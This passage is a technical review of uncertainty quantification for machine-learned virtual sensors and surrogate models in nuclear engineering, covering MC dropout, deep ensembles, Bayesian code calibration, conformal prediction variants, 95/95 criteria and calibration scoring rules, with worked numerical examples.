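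*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave dropout a theoretical basis by showing that a network with dropout before every layer of weights is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a model that feeds one Gaussian process into another. Dropout training can therefore be seen as variational inference with an unusual approximating distribution $q$, the one that dropout induces over the weights. In effect, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and the posterior of the deep Gaussian process.

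*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. A Bayesian posterior would narrow, because the copies would count as further evidence. The paper describes the example as somewhat contrived, but uses it to object that the dropout rate doesn't depend on the data, so the method can't distinguish one observation of a dataset from many.

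A small calculation shows what does set the width. Suppose the last layer of a network adds the outputs of 100 neurons, each contributing 0.3 °C, to predict a temperature 30 °C above the training average. Dropout switches each neuron off with probability $p$ and scales up the others to keep the average the same. The standard deviation from dropout in that layer is

$$0.3\sqrt{100\,\frac{p}{1-p}} = 3\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\ \text{°C}$$

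That is 1.0 °C at a dropout rate of 10%, 1.7 °C at 25% and 3.0 °C at 50%. The number of training examples and their distance from the new input affect this result only through the trained weights.

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) concludes that the dropout distribution fits the original model's posterior poorly and calls the method essentially non-Bayesian. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) tested dropout on simple regression problems. Dropout sometimes predicted less uncertainty in gaps between training points and beyond their range than near the data, whereas Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks predicted more.

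The two sides' results are compatible. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training searches for the dropout distribution closest to a posterior, but even the closest one may be a poor match. For a plant, how dropout behaves away from the training data matters more than whether it is called Bayesian, and the 2025 experiments are a good reason not to use dropout alone to detect unfamiliar conditions. A developer can choose the dropout rate by testing the uncertainty band on held-out data. That may give a useful band, but the support for its width then comes from the test rather than from Bayesian theory.

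### Five methods on a known function

Wu and colleagues compared these methods on synthetic data generated from the curve $x + 0.02x^2 + 5\sin x$, for $x$ between 0 and 10, with noise that rises from 0.1 at both ends to 1.0 in the middle. They drew ten noisy values at each of 100 evenly spaced points, which gave 1,000 training points. The true 95% band is known, so the methods' results can be compared with it.

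| Method | Band compared with the true one |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Nearly constant width |
| Gaussian process | Nearly constant width |
| Plain conformal intervals | Constant width |
| Bayesian network | Slightly narrower where the scatter is small; covered the most points |
| Deep ensemble | Close to the true band everywhere |
| Normalised conformal intervals | Close to the true band with boosted trees, less so with neural networks |

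Conformal methods set the width of the prediction interval from errors on held-out data. The normalised variant also trains a second model to predict the size of the error at each input. This second model predicted the errors poorly when it was a neural network. The version with boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) did much better.

The Gaussian process produced a constant band because the team gave it a constant noise variance. Some versions let the noise vary with the input, but the comparison didn't include one. The result therefore shows a limit of the usual default setting, not of Gaussian processes in general.

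The networks also differed in size, with four hidden layers of 200 to 500 neurons in the dropout network, which used a dropout rate of 25%, and three layers of ten neurons in the Bayesian network. Because the data have ten values at every point along the curve, there is little model uncertainty, and the test mainly measures how well each method learns varying noise. It gives little information about how the methods handle gaps in the data or extrapolation, where a Gaussian process has its main advantage.

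### Neutron flux in the SAFARI-1 reactor

For SAFARI-1, Wu and colleagues trained a separate model for each assembly on the copper-wire measurements. They compared a deep ensemble, a Bayesian network and dropout on two fuel assemblies, one towards the centre of the core and one at its edge. In all three methods, the networks predict a mean and a standard deviation, and were trained on the likelihood loss for 1,000 passes through the data. The researchers chose each design by random search with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves in turn as the validation set. The search gave a dropout rate of 11% for the central assembly.

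All three methods followed the measured flux closely. For both assemblies, the ensemble had the narrowest 95% bands, the Bayesian network's were moderately wider, and dropout's were the widest. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may underestimate uncertainty where the flux varies strongly and that dropout may overestimate it where conditions are stable. They describe the Bayesian network as a balance between the two.

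The team reports no coverage for these bands, so the published results don't show which one is right. The ensemble's band was among the closest to the truth in the synthetic test, so it could be the best here even though it is the narrowest. The wire measurements have a statistical error of about 7%, so a 95% band for a new measurement should extend at least 14% on either side of the estimate. A direct test would be to count how many measurements from a held-out operating cycle fall inside each band.

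Network size may explain some of the difference. With the chosen layer sizes, the dropout network for the central assembly has about 237,000 weights, each ensemble member has 168,000 and the Bayesian network has 53,000. The search picked the best design for each method, as a developer would, so the widths reflect the designs as well as the methods.

### Tuning a physics code through a surrogate

Physics codes contain parameters that engineers can't measure directly, such as the total flow resistance of a coolant loop. Bayesian code calibration, also called inverse uncertainty quantification, infers a distribution for these parameters from experiments. A sampling algorithm tries thousands of parameter values and compares the code's output for each with the measurements. Analysts usually run a surrogate instead of the code, which adds the surrogate's error.

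Xie and colleagues include that error in the covariance of the differences between prediction and measurement:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{exp}} + \Sigma_{\text{code}}$$

$\Sigma_{\text{exp}}$ describes measurement error. $\Sigma_{\text{code}}$ describes the surrogate's error and is zero if the analyst runs the code instead of the surrogate. Where the surrogate is uncertain, $\Sigma$ is larger and a mismatch with the experiment counts less against the proposed parameters.

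Suppose a parameter raises every computed temperature by 2 °C per unit, and an experiment supplies 100 independent readings with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The average reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, so the parameter has a standard deviation of 0.05 units. Now suppose the surrogate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C that shifts all 100 predictions together. The parameter's standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.5^2}/2 = 0.25$ units, so an analyst who ignores the surrogate's error gets a posterior five times too narrow. Adding $0.5^2$ to the variance of each reading separately gives only 0.056 units, because this treats the surrogate's errors as independent and they average out. $\Sigma_{\text{code}}$ therefore has to include the covariances between the surrogate's errors at different readings as well as their variances.

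*Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) says that using only the surrogate's mean generally biases the posterior and gives it the wrong width, and is justified only when the surrogate is highly accurate. *Propagating Surrogate Uncertainty in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) recommends the "expected posterior", which averages the posteriors obtained from all the functions that are plausible under the surrogate. Including the surrogate's variance may still not be enough. *Mitigating surrogate model error in inverse problems via generalised Bayesian inference* (2026) points out that the surrogate's error may not be normally distributed, and proposes a modified posterior that limits the influence of readings far from the model's predictions.

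A Gaussian process gives a variance with each prediction, but a Bayesian network has to run many times to estimate one. Xie and colleagues trained surrogates on 500 runs of TRACE, a reactor code, to tune four parameters against measured cladding temperatures. Their Bayesian network needed 200 runs per prediction to estimate its spread. This was too slow for the sampling, so they approximated most of the standard deviations as linear functions of the predicted value. The approximation is fast, but it gives two sets of parameters with the same predicted value the same uncertainty, even if one set is far from any training run.

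### Fewer code runs for the NACIE loop

Two studies from late 2026 tune a model of NACIE, an Italian test loop about 9 m tall in which buoyancy circulates molten lead-bismuth. The model's four unknown parameters are an error in the heater power, the flow resistance, the heat loss to the surroundings, and the conductivity of a powder layer in the heat exchanger.

In October, Yao and colleagues built a surrogate from 720 runs of the code and tested it on another 80. Each run produces five quantities at 2,000 time points, or 10,000 numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds patterns in how outputs vary together, reduces these to five scores that retain more than 99% of the variance. A separate Gaussian process predicts each score from the four parameters. The average error was below 2% of each quantity's range.

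Drawing 8,000 samples from the posterior took 332 processor-hours with the code and 0.1 with the surrogate, excluding the 800 code runs needed to build and test the surrogate. Direct tuning takes about 10,000 runs, so the surrogate reduces the computation for a single calibration roughly twelvefold. The 3,000-fold reduction that the study reports applies only to evaluating the likelihood.

The posteriors from the code and the surrogate agreed well. For the heat-loss coefficient, the standard deviation was 1.29 W/m²K with the code and between 1.18 and 1.39 with the surrogate, depending on the sampling algorithm. Tuning also improved predictions of held-out data. The 90% band for the heater's inlet temperature narrowed by up to 60%. In a separate steady-state test, the measured flow was outside the 90% interval before tuning and near the centre of the distribution afterwards.

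The second study, *Posterior-Guided Adaptive Surrogate Refinement for Efficient Bayesian Calibration* (Yao, Yee and Lien, 2026), appeared in November and uses the Gaussian process's variance to choose which runs to make:

1. Run the code at 32 well-spread parameter settings, train the surrogate and compute a first posterior.
2. Score the unused settings by the surrogate's variance and their distance from earlier runs, and avoid choosing settings close to one another.
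3. Run a new batch, with three-quarters of the settings in the region the posterior favours and one-quarter elsewhere, in case the early posterior is wrong.
4. Retrain, recompute the posterior, and repeat until its means, its standard deviations and the predicted response stop changing.

With batches of 16, the procedure stopped after 288 runs, 97% fewer than direct tuning. The team also reports 72% fewer runs than for its earlier surrogate, which it says used 1,024. The October study gives the same posterior figures for that surrogate but reports 800 runs, which would make the reduction 64%.

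The sampling algorithm had converged at both the first and fifteenth iterations, yet the posteriors differed in location, width and correlations because the surrogate had improved in between. Convergence checks on the sampler can't detect surrogate error. At the end, the posterior means closely matched those from direct tuning, but the standard deviations for heat loss and powder conductivity were 9% and 8% smaller. This is slightly overconfident, though the October results varied by similar amounts between samplers.

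Both studies fit one extra error, proportional to the predicted value, to cover everything except measurement noise. Neither gives the surrogate's variance its own term in the likelihood, which the October study leaves to future work. The fitted extra error is about 1.3% of the predicted value whether the team uses the code or the finished surrogate, which suggests that the surrogate adds little to the total. But both studies keep only one reading in 30 to reduce the correlation, then treat this error as independent between readings. An error that lasted through the whole transient would still make the posterior too narrow.

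The tuned parameters also have to be sampled jointly. More heat loss to the surroundings and a less conductive powder layer can produce almost the same temperatures, so the experiment determines the combination much better than either value alone. Sampling the two parameters independently would include pairs that the experiment had ruled out, and could make the error band far too wide.

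## Conformal prediction for single values and whole fields

Ensembles, Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks calculate the width of an error band from the model itself, so the width is right only if the assumptions behind the calculation are right. Conformal prediction sets the width from the errors that a trained model makes on a calibration set. If 95% of those errors are smaller than 8 °C, about 95% of future errors should be too, provided that future cases resemble the calibration cases. With a small correction for the limited number of calibration cases, this result can be proved.

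The calibration errors include mistakes that all the members of an ensemble share, which the ensemble's spread doesn't measure. The Biasi hybrid trained on nine measurements, for example, had an average error about three times its spread. If its errors were normally distributed and its spread constant, a conformal calculation would have put the edges of the 95% band nearly 8 spreads from the estimate instead of the usual 1.96.

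Wu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no use of conformal prediction in nuclear engineering. Several studies have used it there since, and they differ in what they calibrate and in how much can be concluded from their coverage figures.

### The rank argument

Let the score of a case be the size of the model's error on it. Suppose there are $n$ calibration scores and one future score, and that they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the future score has probability $1/(n+1)$ of taking each rank from smallest to largest. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this in terms of a bag that holds all $n+1$ cases. Someone who knows the contents but not the order has no reason to think that any one case is more likely than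 another to be the new one.

Now sort the calibration scores and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest. The future score is below $q$ exactly when its rank among all $n+1$ scores is $k$ or less, so

$$P(S_{n+1} \le q) = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

For coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, the developer takes

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, it exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$.

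The "+1" matters when data are scarce. With 20 calibration errors, the ordinary 95th percentile is the 19th smallest error, which gives coverage of only 19/21, or 90.5%. The conformal rule selects the 20th, which gives 95.2%. With fewer than 19 errors, $k$ is larger than $n$, and only an infinitely wide band has a 95% guarantee.

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model, although a poor model gets a wide band. But the developer has to finish the model and decide how to score its errors before looking at the calibration set.

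### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The standard version gets its name from splitting the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the steps:

1. Fit the model $\hat f$ to the training set.
2. For each calibration case, compute the score $S_i = |y_i - \hat f(x_i)|$.
3. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest, with $k$ from the formula above.
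4. For a new input $x$, report the interval $\hat f(x) \pm q$.

For a one-sided upper bound, the developer uses the signed error $y_i - \hat f(x_i)$ as the score and reports $\hat f(x) + q$. The rank argument is unchanged.

Split conformal prediction sets aside labelled data for calibration, which a plant with one laboratory result a day may not be able to spare. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the model for every candidate value of the unknown result. This is usually too slow for a neural network but more practical for simple surrogates. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) applies the full method to polynomial surrogates and measures the benefit as the size of the calibration set that the split method would need for similar coverage.

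### Bands that widen where the model is worse

The basic method gives every prediction the same width. The normalised version divides each error by an estimate $u(x)$ of how large the error is likely to be at that input:

$$S_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat f(x_i)|}{u(x_i)}, \qquad \text{interval} = \hat f(x) \pm q\,u(x)$$

For the illustrative sensor, let $u$ be the ensemble's predicted spread, and suppose the developer has 199 calibration points. Since 0.95 × (199 + 1) = 190, $q$ is the 190th smallest normalised error. If $q$ is 2.6 and the predicted spread at the current input is 3 °C, the band is 541 ± 7.8 °C. The ensemble's own Gaussian band was ±5.9 °C, about a quarter too narrow. The upper end of the new band is 548.8 °C, just over 1 °C below the limit. In the unfamiliar condition where the five members ranged from 529 to 553 °C, the spread was 8.9 °C, so the band becomes ±23 °C.

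Doubling every spread $u$ would halve every normalised error and leave the band unchanged, so it doesn't matter if the spreads are all wrong by the same factor. But if the spreads don't grow where the errors grow, the band won't widen there either. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, sometimes predicts less uncertainty in gaps between training points, and conformal calibration doesn't correct that.

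Developers who have no ensemble can train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error. In the synthetic test by Wu and colleagues, boosted trees predicted the error size well and a neural network predicted it poorly. The second model learned from the first model's errors on the data used to train the first model, and those errors can be small wherever the first model has overfitted. Learning from errors on separate data would be safer.

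Conformalised quantile regression calibrates a network that outputs its own lower and upper bounds. The score is the distance from the true value to the nearest bound, counted as negative if the value lies inside the bounds. If the network gives 536 to 546 °C and the calibration score $q$ is 1.5 °C, the corrected interval is 534.5 to 547.5 °C. If the original bounds were too wide, $q$ is negative and the interval shrinks. The method keeps any asymmetry that the network has learned.

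*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (Lei-Cramer, Jones and Wendelberger, 2026) compared several of these choices on a model of laser fusion. In these experiments, lasers heat a container, which emits X-rays that compress a fuel capsule, and uneven X-rays spoil the result. The model infers two kinds of unevenness, mode 1 and mode 2, from an X-ray image. It was trained on about 90,000 simulations that took more than 20 million processor-hours, and the team used 1,315 further cases for calibration and 1,315 for testing.

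| Method | Mode 2: median width (middle half) | Coverage | Mode 1: median width (middle half) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 0.152 | 89.8% | 0.121 | 89.8% |
| Scaled by the spread of 30 model outputs | 0.144 (0.119–0.174) | 90.5% | 0.112 (0.079–0.141) | 89.0% |
| Scaled by nearest neighbours, 30 outputs | 0.152 (0.126–0.179) | 88.4% | 0.113 (0.084–0.140) | 88.6% |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the 30 training images most like the new one and uses the spread of their true values as $u$. It also works for models that always return the same output for the same input. Its weakness is that the spread can be large where the quantity changes quickly, even if the model follows the change accurately. When three model outputs were averaged instead of 30, the method's median width for mode 2 rose to 0.179, wider than the constant band.

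The median widths differ by less than 10%, so the main gain from scaling is in how it distributes the width. The differences in coverage are too small to rank the methods, because with this many calibration and test cases, the measured coverage of a 90% band has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points from chance alone.

### A separate width for each group

A band with the right marginal coverage can still be too narrow in one operating regime. Suppose 150 of the sensor's 199 calibration points come from full power and 49 from part load. Suppose also that nine normalised errors exceed 2.6, three at full power and six at part load. The single band then covers 98% of the full-power points but only 88% of the part-load points.

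Mondrian conformal prediction sorts the calibration cases into groups and finds a separate $q$ for each group. At full power, the developer takes the 144th smallest of 150 errors, and at part load the 48th smallest of 49. If these are 2.2 and 3.9, a predicted spread of 3 °C gives ±6.6 °C at full power and ±11.7 °C at part load. An estimate of 541 °C is then acceptable at full power, but at part load its band extends to 552.7 °C, above the limit.

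The rank argument applies within each group, so each group has its own 95% guarantee. The grouping has to use information available at prediction time, such as the measured power or the estimate itself, and not the unknown true value. Each group needs at least 19 cases for a finite 95% band and 99 for a finite 99% band.

Making the groups smaller doesn't lead to a guarantee at each individual input. A plant almost never repeats the same combination of continuous readings, so there are no earlier cases to rank the new one against. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, notes that no method can give that guarantee with finite intervals without further assumptions about the data.

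### How much coverage depends on the calibration set

The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and future cases, but a plant usually has only one calibration set. If the errors in that set happen to be small, the band will be too narrow for as long as the plant uses it.

The size of this effect follows from a short proof, which *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) sets out. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution of the scores, so that a band with threshold $q$ has actual coverage $F(q)$. If the scores are independent and continuous, the values $F(S_1), \dots, F(S_n)$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The actual coverage $C$ is the $k$-th smallest of them, and the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers has a Beta distribution:

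$$C \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad \mathbb{E}[C] = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

For 199 calibration points and $k=190$, coverage follows a Beta(190, 10) distribution, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Nine calibration sets in ten give coverage between 92.2% and 97.2%, and 46% of all sets give less than 95%. For the part-load group of 49 points, one set in twenty gives less than about 91%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the lower tail determines how often a developer draws a calibration set that gives low coverage.

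The distribution of coverage narrows slowly as calibration cases are added. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) calculates the number needed by inverting the Beta distribution. By that method, a developer needs about 1,400 calibration cases to have 95% confidence that a nominal 95% band covers at least 94% of cases. The calibration cases must be independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

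### Conformal bands and the 95/95 criterion

The Beta distribution connects conformal prediction with Wilks' formula, which nuclear analysts have used since the early 1990s according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). If the developer uses the largest of $n$ errors as the bound, the actual coverage follows Beta($n$, 1), and the chance that it is below 95% is $0.95^n$. Nineteen errors are enough for 95% coverage on average, but 59 are needed for 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%. Hulsman traces the link back to Wilks' 1941 paper. Split conformal prediction applies Wilks' ordering to a model's errors instead of directly to a measured quantity.

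A developer can therefore meet the 95/95 criterion with a conformal method by choosing a higher rank. With $n$ calibration scores, the number $j$ that may lie above the threshold is the largest for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.05^i\, 0.95^{\,n-i} \le 0.05$$

For 199 scores, $j$ is 4, so the threshold is the 195th smallest instead of the 190th. This table shows the effect on the illustrative sensor, with invented values for the ranked errors and a predicted spread of 3 °C.

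| Band | Ranked error | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, 95% on average | 190th by size: 2.6 | 548.8 °C |
| Two-sided, 95/95 | 195th by size: 3.1 | 550.3 °C |
| Upper bound only, 95% on average | 190th signed: 2.2 | 547.6 °C |
| Upper bound only, 95/95 | 195th signed: 2.7 | 549.1 °C |

The two-sided 95/95 band crosses the limit, while the one-sided 95/95 bound stays below it. An engineer concerned only with high temperatures can therefore have the stronger guarantee and still keep a little margin.

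The extra confidence requires a wider band, but the added width shrinks as the calibration set grows. A 95/95 band has average coverage of 98.3% with 59 scores, 97.5% with 199 and 96.1% with 999. A guarantee on average coverage may be enough for a display that helps operators run the plant efficiently. For a bound in a safety case, regulators will usually also expect the confidence level, which a report of "95% conformal coverage" alone leaves out.

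Both guarantees assume that future cases come from the same conditions as the calibration cases. Plant drift breaks this assumption, but some versions of the method are designed for drifting data. Calibration also can't reveal a constant error in the labels.

### A conformalised neural operator

Many virtual sensors estimate a whole field, such as the temperature at every point of a cross-section. A neural operator is a network that takes a function as input, such as a record of readings over time, and returns a value at any requested location. Kobayashi, Garg and colleagues (2025) combined a neural operator with Monte Carlo dropout and conformal calibration in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators*. They ran each input through the network ten times with 10% dropout to get a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$ at each location $j$, then found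 a separate conformal quantile $q_j$ for each location.

There are three test cases, none of them a reactor. The first predicts turbulent energy in a square cavity of fluid with a moving lid, the second predicts stress in a metal bar under a changing load, and the third estimates the daily dose from cosmic radiation across the Earth's surface from 12 neutron monitors.

| Case | Locations | Calibration fields | Test fields | Average coverage | Lowest coverage of a test field | Test fields below 95% |
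|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity flow | 4,225 | 493 | 495 | 99.68% | 92.59% | 4 |
| Metal bar | 4,756 | 2,384 | 100 | 98.96% | 53.33% | 4 |
| Cosmic radiation | 65,341 | 1,601 | 359 | 98.63% | 1.14% | 15 |

The team describes the coverage as close to the 95% target, but the bands missed between 0.3% and 1.4% of values when they should have missed about 5%. A likely reason is the formula for the interval:

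$$\mu_j \pm 1.96\, q_j\, \sigma_j$$

The factor 1.96 converts a standard deviation into a 95% band when errors are normal. The conformal quantile $q_j$ already scales the band to the actual errors, so using both makes the band almost twice as wide as the conformal method requires. If the normalised errors were normal, $q_j$ would be about 1.96 and the band would extend 3.84 spreads each way, which covers 99.99% of values. The published averages therefore don't show how well the standard method would have performed. The correct formula would have given narrower bands and even lower coverage for the worst fields.

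In the worst case, the radiation map for 10 May 2023, the values at nearly every location on Earth fell outside their bands. The map's error was only 1.9%, compared with 0.31% on the best day, but the bands were too narrow to cover it. An unusual state of the Sun or the Earth's magnetic field could shift the whole map at once, so many locations fell outside their bands at the same time.

The data split may have contributed. The test set has 359 cases, exactly the number one year yields when each prediction needs seven days of input, and both days the team shows are in 2023. If the test set was 2023 and the calibration days came from earlier years, the two sets weren't exchangeable and the guarantee didn't apply.

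### The reactor virtual-sensing paper

In a study of virtual sensing in reactor channels, which Kobayashi and colleagues have since revised, the same group calibrates its bands without the extra 1.96, but only for the simulated heat exchanger. The network estimates pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points on a plane inside the exchanger. The team used 1,082 simulations for training, 154 for calibration and 310 for testing, and ran each input through the network 20 times with dropout.

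Before calibration, the nominal 95% bands covered 97.8% of pressure values and between 94.2% and 95.4% of velocity values. After calibration, coverage for all four quantities was within 0.25 percentage points of 95%. Dropout had already given nearly the right width for velocity, so calibration mainly narrowed the pressure band. The predicted spread also helped indicate where the errors were, with a correlation between spread and error of 0.69 for the best of the four quantities.

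The team first multiplies each spread by a constant so that the normalised errors have a standard deviation of 1, then computes the conformal quantile. The constant has practically no effect on the final interval, since the quantile shrinks by the same factor. It is useful only for plotting the errors against a normal curve.

For each quantity, the team pooled the errors from all locations to find one quantile. The roughly 612,000 scores come from only 154 simulations, and errors at neighbouring points in a simulation tend to be correlated. The 95% coverage is an average over the whole plane, so coverage near the internal fin, where the largest errors occur, could be well below that. The result is good evidence that the method works on new simulations of the same kind. Extending the result to the reactor channel would need calibration fields for the channel, and a claim about a real channel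 would need measurements.

### Why 95% at each location is not 95% for the field

If 20 locations each have 95% coverage and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 true values lie inside their bands is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

At the other extreme, the errors may all rise and fall together. The bands on the operator's display would then contain every true value 95% of the time and none of them the other 5%. Both plants have 95% coverage at every location, but in the first, at least one true value would lie outside its band about 64% of the time.

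One remedy is to raise the coverage of each band. If each of the 20 locations has 99.75% coverage, the chance of a miss anywhere is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, however the errors are related. But a 99.75% conformal band needs at least 399 calibration cases. For the 3,977 points of the heat exchanger, the same approach would need 79,539.

A maximum-error score is much more economical. For each calibration field $i$, the developer finds the largest normalised error at any location:

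$$S_i = \max_j \frac{|y_{ij} - \hat y_{ij}|}{u_{ij}}$$

The threshold $q$ is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, and the band at each location $j$ is $\hat y_j \pm q\,u_j$. All the true values in a new field lie inside their bands exactly when the field's largest normalised error is at most $q$. Since each field has one score, the rank argument applies to fields, and at least 95% of them will be covered at every location. This holds however strongly neighbouring locations are correlated, provided that the fields are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a simpler version as an exercise, with the same half-width for every component of a vector.

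Suppose the illustrative reactor has 20 hot channels and the developer has 199 complete sets of temperatures. If the 190th smallest of the maxima is 3.6, a channel with a spread of 3 °C gets a band of ±10.8 °C instead of ±7.8 °C. For a channel estimated at 541 °C, the upper end of the band rises to 551.8 °C, which is above the limit.

For normal errors, the extra width grows slowly with the number of locations. The band must extend 3.02 standard deviations each way for 20 independent locations and 4.36 for 3,977, and less if the errors are correlated. Real errors often have heavier tails, so a few badly predicted points can widen the band everywhere. Dividing errors by a good estimate of local spread therefore matters more for a field than for a single value.

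Many limits apply only to the most extreme value in the field. An engineer who needs to know only whether the hottest channel is below 550 °C can use the error in the predicted peak temperature as the score. Each field then has a single score, so the ordinary method applies, and the bound is usually narrower than the one for the whole field. Mendizábal Sanz uses the same idea to handle several limits, keeping only the largest ratio from each run.

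### Adding uncertainty to frozen cross-section networks

Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne added conformal bands to already trained networks for multigroup cross sections in a large study, *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (October 2026). A cross section measures how likely a nucleus is to react with a neutron. Reactor codes average it over ranges of neutron energy, and the average depends on the fuel's composition. In an effect called self-shielding, a nuclide that absorbs strongly at certain energies removes most of the neutrons there, which lowers its own average reaction rate.

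The team ran 10,000 simulations of a single fuel rod in water, varying the concentrations of 90 nuclides. The networks use these concentrations to predict the ratio of shielded to unshielded cross-section for each nuclide, across four reactions and eight energy ranges, for a total of 2,880 outputs. The team set aside 1,500 simulations for testing and another 1,500 for both validation and calibration. Training stopped when the validation error reached a target, so the calibration data had some influence on the networks. The effect is probably small because the stopping rule is so simple.

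There were five of these networks, with mean errors from about 1% down to 0.125%. For each, the team trained two small uncertainty networks and left the original weights unchanged. One predicts the original network's error, $\hat\delta$, and the other predicts the random noise in the simulation, $\hat\sigma$. Both take their inputs from the original network's last hidden layer. The normaliser combines them:

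$$u(x) = \sqrt{\hat\delta(x)^2 + \hat\sigma(x)^2}$$

This is convenient for a plant that has already tested and approved a model, because its estimates do not change.

With a single constant width, the bands covered too many values where self-shielding was weak and too few where it was strong. Normalising restored part of the missing coverage. The team then grouped the calibration data either by the predicted strength of the shielding or by output, with a separate quantile for each of the 2,880 outputs. The table shows the mean width of the 99% bands, with the worst overshoot in brackets. The worst overshoot is the largest error in the test set divided by the half-width of its band.

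| Target error of the network | By shielding, plain | By shielding, normalised | By output, plain | By output, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.0986 (18.3) | 0.0414 (2.6) | 0.0454 (2.7) | 0.0424 (2.6) |
| 0.75% | 0.0846 (26.3) | 0.0341 (3.8) | 0.0351 (3.2) | 0.0334 (2.4) |
| 0.5% | 0.0659 (55.4) | 0.0249 (8.1) | 0.0242 (4.3) | 0.0231 (3.8) |
| 0.25% | 0.0329 (92.6) | 0.0118 (40.2) | 0.0121 (8.2) | 0.0105 (6.9) |
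| 0.1% | 0.0166 (83.0) | 0.0082 (85.9) | 0.0059 (21.1) | 0.0057 (15.6) |

When the team grouped by shielding, the uncertainty networks made the 99% bands 50% to 64% narrower and the 95% bands 19% to 35% narrower. Overshoots also became much smaller for the less accurate networks. Coverage doesn't measure the size of overshoots, which can matter more to a plant than the number of misses. For the illustrative sensor's band of ±7.8 °C, a worst overshoot of 2.6 would mean an error of 2.6 × 7.8 = 20 °C, while an overshoot of 18.3 would mean an error of 143 °C.

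Nichols and colleagues call the improvement dramatic, but its size depends heavily on the comparison. Giving each output its own quantile, without uncertainty networks, produced bands about as narrow as the normalised ones grouped by shielding, and 29% narrower for the most accurate network. Its worst overshoots were also similar or smaller. Adding the uncertainty networks to this simpler method narrowed the 99% bands by only 3% to 13%. The team observes that uncertainty varies mostly between outputs. A developer with many outputs and enough calibration data should therefore try a separate quantile for each output before training anything else.

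For the most accurate network, normalising increased the worst overshoot when the data were grouped by shielding, from 83.0 to 85.9 half-widths for the 99% band and from 191.0 to 195.5 for the 95% band. In about 95% of this network's predictions, the simulation's noise was larger than the predicted model error, so the uncertainty network had few clear examples of model error to learn from. The reported noise was also too large, because the simulation software treats reaction rate and neutron flux as independent even though both come from the same simulated neutrons. The team plans to rerun the simulations to correct this.

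The 99% coverage applies to each output separately. For a typical fuel composition, about 29 of the 2,880 cross-sections will lie outside their bands, and a reactor calculation uses all the cross-sections together. Calibrating on the maximum error over all 2,880 outputs would cover them jointly, and the 1,500 simulations already available for calibration would be enough. The resulting band would still describe only the difference between the networks and the simulation, because the study leaves out the uncertainty in the underlying nuclear data.

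## Testing whether the stated confidence is true

About 95% of true values should lie inside a 95% band, and test data can show whether they do. Ordinary error measures can't test this because they use only the estimates, not the band. Two soft sensors with the same estimates have the same root-mean-square error, even if one has a band ten times as wide. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, therefore recommends specialised measures, preferably proper scoring rules.

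### Coverage, width, calibration curve and proper scores

The two simplest checks are the coverage on test data and the mean width of the bands, which doesn't depend on the true values.

A calibration curve extends the coverage check to every confidence level. For a probability $p$, the model predicts for each test case a value that the truth should stay below with probability $p$. The developer counts the fraction of true values that do stay below, $F_{\text{obs}}(p)$, and repeats this for all $p$ from 0 to 1. If the predictions are well calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal. The area between the two is the calibration error:

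$$A = \int_0^1 \big|F_{\text{obs}}(p) - p\big|\,dp$$

A proper score compares a whole predicted distribution with the value that occurred. On average, no prediction scores better than the true distribution, so a developer gains nothing by overstating or understating the spread. The negative log-likelihood, which also trains variance-predicting networks, is one such score. Another is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

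$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t) - \mathbb{1}\{t \ge y\}\big)^2\,dt$$

$F(t)$ is the predicted probability that the value is at most $t$, and the second term is a step from 0 to 1 at the true value $y$. The score has the units of the estimated quantity, and lower is better. For a single predicted value without any spread, it equals the absolute error. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and with $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, it is

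$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\Big[z\,\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big) + 2\varphi(z) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big]$$

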